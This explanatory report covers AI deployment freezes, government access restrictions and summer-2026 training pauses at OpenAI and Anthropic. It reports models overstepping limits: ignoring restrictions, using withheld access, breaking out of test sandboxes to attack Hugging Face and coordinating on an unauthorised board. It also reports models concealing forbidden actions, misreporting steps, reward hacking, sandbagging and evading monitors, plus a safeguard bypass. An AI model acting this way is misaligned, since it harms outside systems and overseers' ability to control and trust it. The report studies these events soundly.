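- Attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 catalogued flaws that he traced to Anthropic. That could mean that the flaws are of little use to attackers, or that defenders got to them in time.

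He gives a more telling example in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, whose maintainers had judged 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's new scanning service. They decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and rated the other six as low severity. Nobody at Anthropic reviews the service's findings before they go out, so it isn't quite fair to compare these results with the company's 94 per cent accuracy rate for human-checked findings. The example still shows that unchecked reports can make a lot of work for volunteers.

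Owners who fix their own code have moved much faster. Anthropic reported that by late May, business customers had used Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on sale, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Defenders could make this kind of progress without exclusive access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld to keep it from attackers.

H seems to be getting shorter. On 16 November 2026, Anthropic announced in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* that it would cut the time before it publishes a serious flaw from 90 days to 30, for reports made from January 2027. It explained that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, and that it no longer expected flaws to stay private for months. It also gave maintainers 30 more days for serious flaws that had already passed the old deadline.

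The head start gave organisations with their own engineers several useful months. In open-source software, it mostly moved the delay from finding flaws to checking and fixing them, and a longer freeze would help there only if more people were available to do that work. Even the patch count overstates the benefit, because a patch protects only those who have installed it, and Anthropic doesn't count installations.

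### What happened inside the company

Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview widely while the company withheld it from the public. Because it was more reliable than earlier models, they often gave it more access to the company's systems and supervised it less. Anthropic observed a "few dozen significant incidents" in that internal use, nearly all with early versions of the model.

Typically the model ignored a restriction while trying to finish an assigned task. It used access that staff had deliberately withheld. It put internal technical material on a public website against an employee's wishes. Asked to stop one test run, it shut down other people's runs as well. In fewer than one interaction in 100,000, early versions took an action that they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide it.

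Anthropic is fairly confident that the model had no hidden aims of its own and was completing users' tasks by unwanted means. The company adjusted the training several times because of the incidents. It found no clear case of concealment in the final version, though that version still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom thezvi quotes, thought this was the wrong response because the incidents were signs of internal workings that nobody understands, and training the signs away leaves the workings in place. Drake Thomas of Anthropic disagreed with much of that, but had wanted the system card to convey that the safety processes of 2026 did not bode well for handling superintelligence.

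Anthropic says Mythos Preview is its best-aligned model to date but probably also poses the greatest alignment-related risk of its models. It compares the model to an expert mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients up more dangerous climbs. In *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) object to the comparison because climbers choose to go up the mountain. They think people's dependence on AI will be more like passengers' dependence on an aircraft's engines. Under either comparison, a more reliable model can pose more risk. If it fails half as often but does ten times the damage when it fails, the expected damage is five times as great.

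### What the 24-hour review missed

Anthropic admits that it didn't know how much risk the early versions posed when it first let staff use them. Monitoring during training had detected loosely similar behaviour, but it wasn't clear how that would carry over to real work. The company's automated tests were bad at imitating long sessions on networked computers, where the trouble arose.

The 24-hour review had the same weakness. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) ran about a dozen quick checks in parallel. They looked for hidden abilities and attempts to evade safeguards, replayed a week of real coding requests from staff, and tried to get the model to steal its own weights, but it refused. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. However, they noticed that the model was better than its predecessor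 at carrying out a secret side task without alerting a monitor, and that it sometimes claimed to have performed steps it had not.

None of this caught the behaviour that later worried Anthropic most. Rare behaviour is hard to find in a day. If a model does something with probability p in each session, the chance that testers see it at least once in n sessions is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Testers need about 300,000 sessions to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 sessions, and those sessions would also have to resemble real use. Anthropic kept the test group small for safety, which limited the variety of situations. It later found that the short deadline had focused attention on the most blatant failures. It still thinks the review was worthwhile and plans to repeat it for future models with better preparation.

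A longer review would help, but good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in real use when the model may be considering whether it is being tested. Anthropic found internal evidence of this in about 29 per cent of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. Verma and Tkeshelashvili conclude that tests before use remain necessary but can't be the main safeguard. They would rely more on introducing a model in stages, monitoring it while it is in use and periodically renewing permission to use it.

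### A freeze with internal use left open

All the incidents in the system card happened before the public could use the model, so a freeze on public release would not have prevented them. The restriction reduced the chance that outsiders would misuse Mythos Preview, but it did not address misalignment inside Anthropic, where the model had access to the company's own code and credentials. Anthropic spent one day reviewing the decision to start internal use. thezvi considers that decision potentially the most important of all, because a badly misaligned model could do fatal damage from inside the company.

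A freeze that covered internal use would have prevented the incidents in everyday work, but Anthropic discovered the worst behaviour by watching its staff use the model, and then trained the final version to avoid it. If it had banned internal use and later released the model based on tests alone, its customers might have been the first to see that behaviour. The evidence favours restricting internal use rather than banning it, for example by giving a small group of users limited access under close monitoring for weeks rather than a day.

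The restriction didn't slow development either. Anthropic trained and released a successor within nine weeks of announcing that it would withhold Mythos Preview. Its technical staff used the model while the public had no access, and in survey results that thezvi quotes, they estimated that it made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. Anthropic doesn't think this made progress four times as fast, since research also depends on computing power and other things. It estimates that doubling the overall pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger.

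By August Anthropic had another model, somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, that it intended to use only internally (thezvi, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Some critics consider such a gap between internal and public models harmful in itself.

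## Government limits on access: Italy in 2023 and the United States in June 2026

Anthropic could end its own restriction on Mythos Preview at any time, but when a government restricts access, the developer has to satisfy the government before restoring it. Italy's data protection authority took ChatGPT offline in 2023 over privacy concerns. In June 2026, the US government restricted access to the newest models of two companies, two weeks apart, over cybersecurity concerns.

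| Model | Who lost access or had to wait | From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Users in Italy | 31 March 2023 | 28 April 2023 | 28 |
| Claude Fable 5 | All users | 12 June 2026 | 1 July 2026 | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 | All but about 20 companies at first | 26 June 2026 | 9 July 2026 | 13 |

### ChatGPT's four weeks offline in Italy

The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, announced an emergency order against OpenAI on 31 March 2023, just over two weeks after GPT-4 came out. OpenAI had to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy until it complied with the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. The Garante said OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train models. It also said that ChatGPT gave out false information about people, and that OpenAI did not check users' ages although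 its terms excluded children under 13. A leak on 20 March had exposed some users' conversations and payment details.

Sam Altman replied that OpenAI thought it was following all privacy laws, but the company blocked visitors from Italy and refunded customers there who had subscribed in March. Read literally, the order also covered Italians' data in training sets. OpenAI kept its models, though, and could still train new ones and use them internally.

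In April the Garante listed what OpenAI had to do to get the order lifted. OpenAI published more about its use of personal data, gave Europeans a form to opt out of having their data used for training, offered a way to request the deletion of false information, and made Italian users confirm their age. It restored ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April. The changes concerned privacy and children, and they did not reduce the model's capabilities, which the Garante had not objected to.

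### What economists measured in Italy

The ban was sudden and neighbouring countries had none, so economists could treat it as a natural experiment. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky did this first, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, from 2023. They took the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers, in Italy and other European countries, on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change elsewhere from the change in Italy:

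effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (elsewhere after − elsewhere before)

The subtraction removes anything that affected programmers in all the countries equally, such as the time of year. Italian output fell by about half in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered, even though ChatGPT stayed offline for more than three more weeks.

Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked at Google searches and at the use of Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. They compared Italy with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other countries that had followed the same pattern before the ban. Italians' use of tools to bypass the block rose significantly. The economists concluded that people quickly found ways around the restriction but lost working time doing so.

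The 50 per cent figure is a poor guide to what people lose when they lose access to a model. The same economists studied the ban again in 2024, in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, using daily data on more than 36,000 GitHub users, and found much more mixed results. Less experienced users briefly produced more and better code after losing ChatGPT, while experienced users became less productive at routine tasks.

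*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, a 2023 paper by Jeremy Bertomeu and co-authors, found that Italian companies highly exposed to generative AI had share returns about 9 per cent lower during the ban than less exposed companies.

That fall is far too large for four weeks without ChatGPT to explain. If a company is worth 15 times its annual profit and the ban costs it a whole month's profit, its value should fall by 1/12 ÷ 15, or about 0.6 per cent. Investors may have expected a much longer ban, or stricter Italian rules afterwards. Other news in the same weeks may also have hurt the exposed companies more than others.

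A ban in one country can show what happens to users in the days and weeks after they lose a product, because they can be compared with people in neighboring countries who still have it. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of a worldwide deployment freeze. Italians could regain access to ChatGPT by appearing to be in France, but this would not work if the freeze applied everywhere. A freeze on new releases would also let people keep the tools they already use, so most of the disruption that Kreitmeir and Raschky measured would not occur. Neither group of researchers measured misuse, and losing one mid-sized market for a month probably had little effect on how fast OpenAI developed its models.

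### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities. The order also stated that nothing in that part authorised a compulsory licence for developing or releasing a model. On 12 June the Commerce Department used a different power, export control, against two models that Anthropic had released on 9 June.

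The directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export, called a "deemed export".

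Anthropic switched off both models for all users, although Americans could lawfully have kept their access. It explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the directive took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

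The directive also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, while Anthropic's earlier restriction on Mythos Preview had not applied to its staff. Nationality is a strange criterion for controlling a dangerous model, because a foreign researcher testing Fable 5 for Anthropic had to stop, but an American criminal could have kept using it if Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality. In its public statements, Anthropic mentioned no limits on American staff or on training, and it trained at least one new safety system during the suspension.

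The government cited national security, but its letter gave no details. Its concern came from a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. A bypass that worked for every kind of request would have given the public that ability.

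Anthropic replied that this bypass was narrow and exposed nothing new. In its tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the government published no evidence against it. By Anthropic's account, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

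Anthropic also objected to the procedure. By 12 June, when it issued its statement, it had received only verbal evidence from the government. It argued that nobody can yet build a model that resists every bypass, so applying the same standard to the whole industry would essentially halt all new releases by frontier developers. Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, but it wanted the law to set out a transparent and fair process for doing so, based on technical facts.

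Much of this dispute is about whether a bypass matters in itself or only for what it adds to the tools that attackers already have. Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its proposal scores a bypass on four things:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
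- how little work it takes to turn the result into a real attack;
- how easily other people can find or obtain the technique.

If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique scores close to zero on the first of these. Neither the government nor the industry had such a scale in June.

### How the controls ended

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that the talks had made "significant progress", according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. In a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable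 5. The word "approve" suggests licensing, which the administration had disclaimed four weeks earlier.

Anthropic had added a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens users' requests and the model's output. It blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also blocks a larger number of harmless requests during ordinary coding. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days, users complained of tighter limits on coding and blocked answers to basic biology questions.

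Anthropic also promised to give government testers expanded early access to any future model that materially advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to its safeguards. The company said it would tell officials quickly about serious bypasses and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It presented these commitments as building on nearly two years of earlier cooperation, so it is hard to tell how much it promised because of the suspension and how much it would have offered anyway.

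The new classifier probably did little to stop attackers, who could get the same help from weaker models, and it burdened legitimate users. The promise of early access may matter more, since it applies to models not yet released to the public.

Customers got no notice of the shutdown. Greenberg Traurig advised them to look for all internal tools that might call the two models, including automated agents and tools that switched to the newest model by default, and to disable or reroute them. The firm warned that moving to another model could need its own review because of promises to customers or data-handling rules. Anthropic gave no figure for lost revenue. Its first statement described Fable 5 as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people", although the model had been out for only three days.

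### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

The government also held back the next model from OpenAI, which might otherwise have gained from its rival's absence. Two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Axios' source said GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards. Lutnick also wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model.

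The preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and knew it might have to stagger the release, but Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reports that it had not expected the government to approve each customer. In practice, OpenAI sent names to officials, who gave feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026).

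OpenAI complied but objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), named after the strongest of the three versions. The company said this kind of process keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems, and that it did not want the arrangement to become the long-term default. Altman called the limited launch "bad news" in a public post.

OpenAI also judged the model less dangerous than the restriction might suggest. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, GPT-5.6 Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI therefore placed it below the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. But on ExploitBench, which tests how well models exploit software flaws, OpenAI found it competitive with Mythos Preview while using about a third as much output. Officials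 therefore had some reason to be wary of GPT-5.6 in June if Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release in April.

OpenAI had most of the model's safeguards in place before the preview. It had used more than 700,000 GPU hours to run automated attacks on its own defences, looking for bypasses that would work across many kinds of request. It had also built a system that can pause an answer while a larger model reviews the conversation. Human testing was due to continue for two more weeks, and OpenAI wanted to learn from the first customers whether its filters blocked legitimate work. The preview therefore gave OpenAI time to adjust its safeguards, but the company did not report any major new safeguard that the government had demanded.

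The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the next day in ChatGPT, in its coding tool Codex and through its API. The delay lasted 13 days, close to the couple of weeks Altman had hoped for. Notebookcheck lists the same prices OpenAI announced in June.

The request covered only customers' access, not training or OpenAI's own use of the model, so the company could keep working on a successor while it waited. The two restrictions overlapped for five days, when the public could use neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6. Anthropic then had Fable 5 on sale for eight days before OpenAI's launch. Delays this short could affect which model a customer tries first, but they do not show what a long freeze would do to either business.

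### What became of the voluntary framework

Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. A rejected draft from May had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The order's wording places the 30 days before release to partners, so the public could wait longer than that, though news reports usually describe the 30 days as coming before public release.

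The administration finished the framework at the start of August, close to its deadline, and reviewed it with companies at the White House on 4 August. The companies agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The White House chose not to publish it. Forlini's *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected that a country can't regulate its most important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". The text was still secret on 13 October, when Adam Conner published *The Many Open Questions* (2026) about it.

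Most public information about the framework comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. Developers would keep the models in high-security environments during the review, with detailed logs of who uses them and limits on employees' access. If those limits apply to the developer's own staff, the review restricts internal deployment too. The effect would be small, though, because officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, and staff may have used them for months by then.

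Critics doubt that the framework is voluntary. Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the export controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer. He accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the June action may have been legitimate. He objects to a president doing it in secret, without clear authority from Congress, who could use the same power to favour friends. Conner points out that the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to supply a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the same administration, also sees an informal licensing regime with no consistent rules.

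The timing gives this argument some support, because OpenAI accepted a restriction it disliked two weeks after Anthropic had lost its best models. But according to Axios, OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the directive, so fear of the same treatment can't be the whole explanation. Google also gave the government early access to its Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber model in July.

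A larger gap is that the framework excludes open models, which a developer cannot withdraw after a mistake. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours of the directive, but nobody could do that with Kimi K2.7, which found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. The framework also relies on companies wanting the US government's goodwill, and *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) quotes a person familiar with the discussions as saying that China "doesn't care about that".

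## The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in summer 2026

The US government's framework covers models that are nearly ready for release. In July 2026, a model that OpenAI never intended to release broke into other companies' systems during an internal test. OpenAI then paused part of its training for safety reasons for the first time, and Anthropic paused part of its own after similar incidents.

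### Damage during testing

During a hard cybersecurity test at OpenAI, several models got past the controls that kept them off the internet. They searched other companies' systems for the test's answers and compromised servers at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. They also took over part of OpenAI's research network. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes most of this to a research model of about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, and a smaller part to Sol itself. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models also hacked four services that OpenAI did not name.

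The models had weaker safeguards than customers' versions because OpenAI wanted to measure what they could do. It later found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack the systems around it. The test also contributed, because 198 of its 898 tasks (22 per cent) had never been solved by any OpenAI model and the agents (models working through many steps without a person) rarely gave up. The agents traded notes on an unauthorised message board, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198.

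A team at OpenAI had noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't know how serious it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such warning signs. Hugging Face detected the intrusion without OpenAI's help. OpenAI connected it with its own test on 20 July, nine days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's servers.

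OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents, disclosed by the company on 30 July, in which Claude models got into real computer systems. An outside tester had left internet access on by mistake, although the models had been told there was none. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test that did allow internet access. Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: they seemed to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and they would take harmful actions to finish a narrow task.

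A deployment freeze would not have prevented these incidents, because none of them involved customers. OpenAI was never going to release its research model, and Mythos Preview misbehaved inside Anthropic. A ban on training new models would not have stopped the July test either, because the models already existed. But the trouble at OpenAI began in training runs in May and June, when agents first set up the message board. During RL a model often practises by running code and using tools, so it can do damage before its training is finished.

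### What each company stopped

The companies announced several overlapping halts, which news reports often merged into one.

| Company | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Frontier models in research clusters running code or using tools with possible internet access | From late July, with work resuming in stages |
| OpenAI | RL on the newest models intended for release, including Astra | Two weeks |
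| OpenAI | Astra work that did not meet the strictest security rules | From 7 August; much of it was still paused on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Changes to its RL environments | About a month from April |
| Anthropic | Cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Briefly for internal tests; external tests had resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Several weeks; most RL was running again by 31 August |

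On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) described the two-week pause and the hold on OpenAI's largest run. The company continued smaller training runs, other research and work on its products. Neither company's account mentions a halt to pretraining. These pauses were therefore almost the reverse of the moratoria proposed in 2023, which targeted large pretraining runs. The companies stopped the stage in which models act and, according to Anthropic's evidence, often learn to cheat.

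An RL environment is a practice task and the program that scores it. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. Some allowed reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. The company had also found that it had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning in a fraction of its runs, which might teach a model to hide what it is doing. During an April freeze on changes to the environments, Anthropic rebuilt the system and flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use, restoring them only after repairs. The freeze did not necessarily stop training on sound environments.

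In February, Anthropic had already discarded three days of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning after the model began writing notes to "the reviewer", including on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. The model had also learned to add excessive disclaimers to earn a reward for honesty. Anthropic returned to an earlier checkpoint, changed the environments and resumed training.

Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real RL environments that models had exploited or could exploit, to see how such environments affect behavior. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. Ordinary training would contain a much smaller share of such environments, and Anthropic doesn't think they are the only cause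 of the summer's incidents. Still, the experiment supports pausing training to repair RL environments, because if only the release were delayed, the model would keep training on the flawed ones.

### Astra's path to release

While OpenAI was dealing with the break-ins, it was also preparing Astra, a model that was not involved in them. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests OpenAI may have been the first leading developer to commit to slowing work on its own model over cyber risk.

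"Critical" is the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. A model reaches it in cybersecurity by meeting either of two conditions:

- it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help;
- it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when a person gives it only a broad goal.

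Forlini reports that the policy committed OpenAI to pausing development at this level until it had better protections. Part of the slowdown therefore followed from a rule, whereas Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview without a rule requiring it. But OpenAI was also rewriting its rule. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of the framework dated from 2023.

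On 1 September, in its announcement *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold and judged the model's new safeguards good enough for release. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, and initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

### What the time bought

OpenAI used the pauses to separate its research systems from the internet and from one another, so that a single breach would no longer give a model internet access. It also extended monitoring to all RL and testing in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity, and more powerful AI systems then examine anything suspicious. When one of the most serious alerts occurs, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause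 the work.

This monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much inference compute (the computing power used to run the models) as the work it covers. The increase across the whole company is smaller. If monitored work took up half of OpenAI's inference compute, monitoring would add about 10 per cent to the total. Unlike the two-week pause, this use of compute continues for as long as the monitoring does.

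OpenAI also reported better behaviour from Astra than from Sol:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to attack surrounding systems instead of doing the assigned task | 56% of tests | None |
| Refusals of forbidden cyber requests that try to get past safeguards | 59% | 91.5% |
| Flags for more serious misbehaviour in over 54,000 simulated coding tasks | Baseline | About half as many |

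OpenAI built the test in the first row from the hardest tasks in the July evaluation and ran both models without production safeguards. A model can show no failures in a test like this and still fail in rare cases. The second result means that Astra failed to refuse forbidden requests about a fifth as often as Sol did.

These results don't show how much the pauses helped. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to several long-running projects, some of which began with pretraining. Nobody can compare the released model with a version of Astra that OpenAI trained without pausing. The new security and monitoring are easier to credit to the pauses, because OpenAI held work back until both were in place.

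Astra is also harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, reports that the model has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which the model was asked to behave this way. Even so, the monitoring system that OpenAI spent part of the summer extending works less well on Astra.

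One change may last longer. OpenAI now requires a model like Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it internally. Anthropic had run a similar check on Mythos Preview in a single day.

### How much the pauses delayed

OpenAI wrote that the measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure for the delay. It also did not say when the slowdown began, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI уповільнила розробку моделі Astra після інциденту зі зломом Hugging Face* (2026), a Ukrainian report that relays The Guardian. On 19 August, 杨's *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练* reported that executives gave no estimate of how long the new security procedures would delay work. Mia Glaese, who works on safety and alignment at OpenAI, said then that the company was far from back to normal. OpenAI restarted its largest RL run nine days later, but it was still holding back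 some smaller experimental runs in September.

OpenAI's pause may not have delayed Astra itself much. In August, thezvi noted that forecasters already expected the model in September, and quoted Sam Altman saying that the slowdown affected "further-out releases". The training run that OpenAI held until 28 August was for future versions of Astra. The hold lasted at most 39 days if it began on or after 20 July, when OpenAI discovered its part in the break-in.

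Even that is an upper limit on the delay to one run. Progress as a whole could be delayed less, because researchers could learn from small runs while the large one waited. But moving people and computing power to safety work could slow projects that OpenAI never formally paused. Greg Brockman said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that OpenAI had put a quarter of its production engineers on securing its own systems, and that safety, security and alignment were becoming "almost the bottleneck to development".

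The time Anthropic lost is just as hard to estimate. Starting in the spring, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer, before the July incidents.

Compute overhang was a minor issue for pauses this short. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, as in the earlier example, it grows by about 6 per cent in two weeks and 17 per cent in 39 days. The jump when a developer restarted would be far smaller than the one critics of a long moratorium fear.

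### The commitment that Anthropic had dropped

Five months before the incidents, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause on its own if it could not make stronger models safe. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, set capability levels and the protections each would need. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety work fell behind. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the promise also covered deployment.

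Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's main argument is that a pause by a careful developer could make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

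Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in an accompanying explanation. It had found its capability thresholds much harder to apply than it expected. For instance, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing did not show that the risk was high, and stronger models had arrived by the time longer laboratory studies finished. The US government had also shown little interest in safety rules, and some of the planned protections might be impossible for a single company. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had called the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible".

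Some of the new policy's commitments depend on competitors doing the same. Anthropic also promised to publish nonbinding safety goals and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that no developer's safety commitments were worth much. Rivals had less reason to bind themselves if Anthropic would not.

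Both companies paused some training without waiting for an agreement. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's August announcement with Anthropic's statement, four days earlier, that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. By the end of the month, Anthropic had disclosed its own pause of several weeks on higher-risk RL. That pause was probably under way when Anthropic made its statement, but it covered only some environments, and Anthropic may have been talking about a broader halt.

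These events weaken the claim that competition makes any pause by one company impossible, but a short pause is a much easier case than the one Anthropic had described. Suppose a pause would prevent expected damage D, the company itself would suffer a share s of that damage, and waiting would cost the company L. A company that considers only its own interests will pause alone if

s × D > L

If s, the company's share of the damage, is 10 per cent and waiting costs the company $100 million, a pause must prevent more than $1 billion of damage before the company gains from it. A pause that prevents $200 million of damage might be worth that cost for society as a whole, but the company would keep training.

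Self-interest alone gave OpenAI good reason to pause in July. Its agents had attacked its own network and exposed it to legal liability, and a halt of a few weeks was a relatively small sacrifice. Joshua Saxe, quoted by thezvi, makes this point when he describes the company as a rational business pursuing its self-interest. thezvi gives OpenAI more credit and calls the pauses a substantial step, but accepts that a sceptic could see them as mostly work OpenAI would have had to do anyway. A year-long halt to address a risk that falls mainly on other people would be a far harder test of either company's willingness to stop alone.

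### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support work on tools for a slowdown. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it soon afterwards. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

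The signatories were especially worried that AI might soon automate AI research and produce its own successors faster than people could understand or control them. They wanted the work on tools to be international. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause later, with outside support. Senator Bernie Sanders went further in August, asking the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause AI development.

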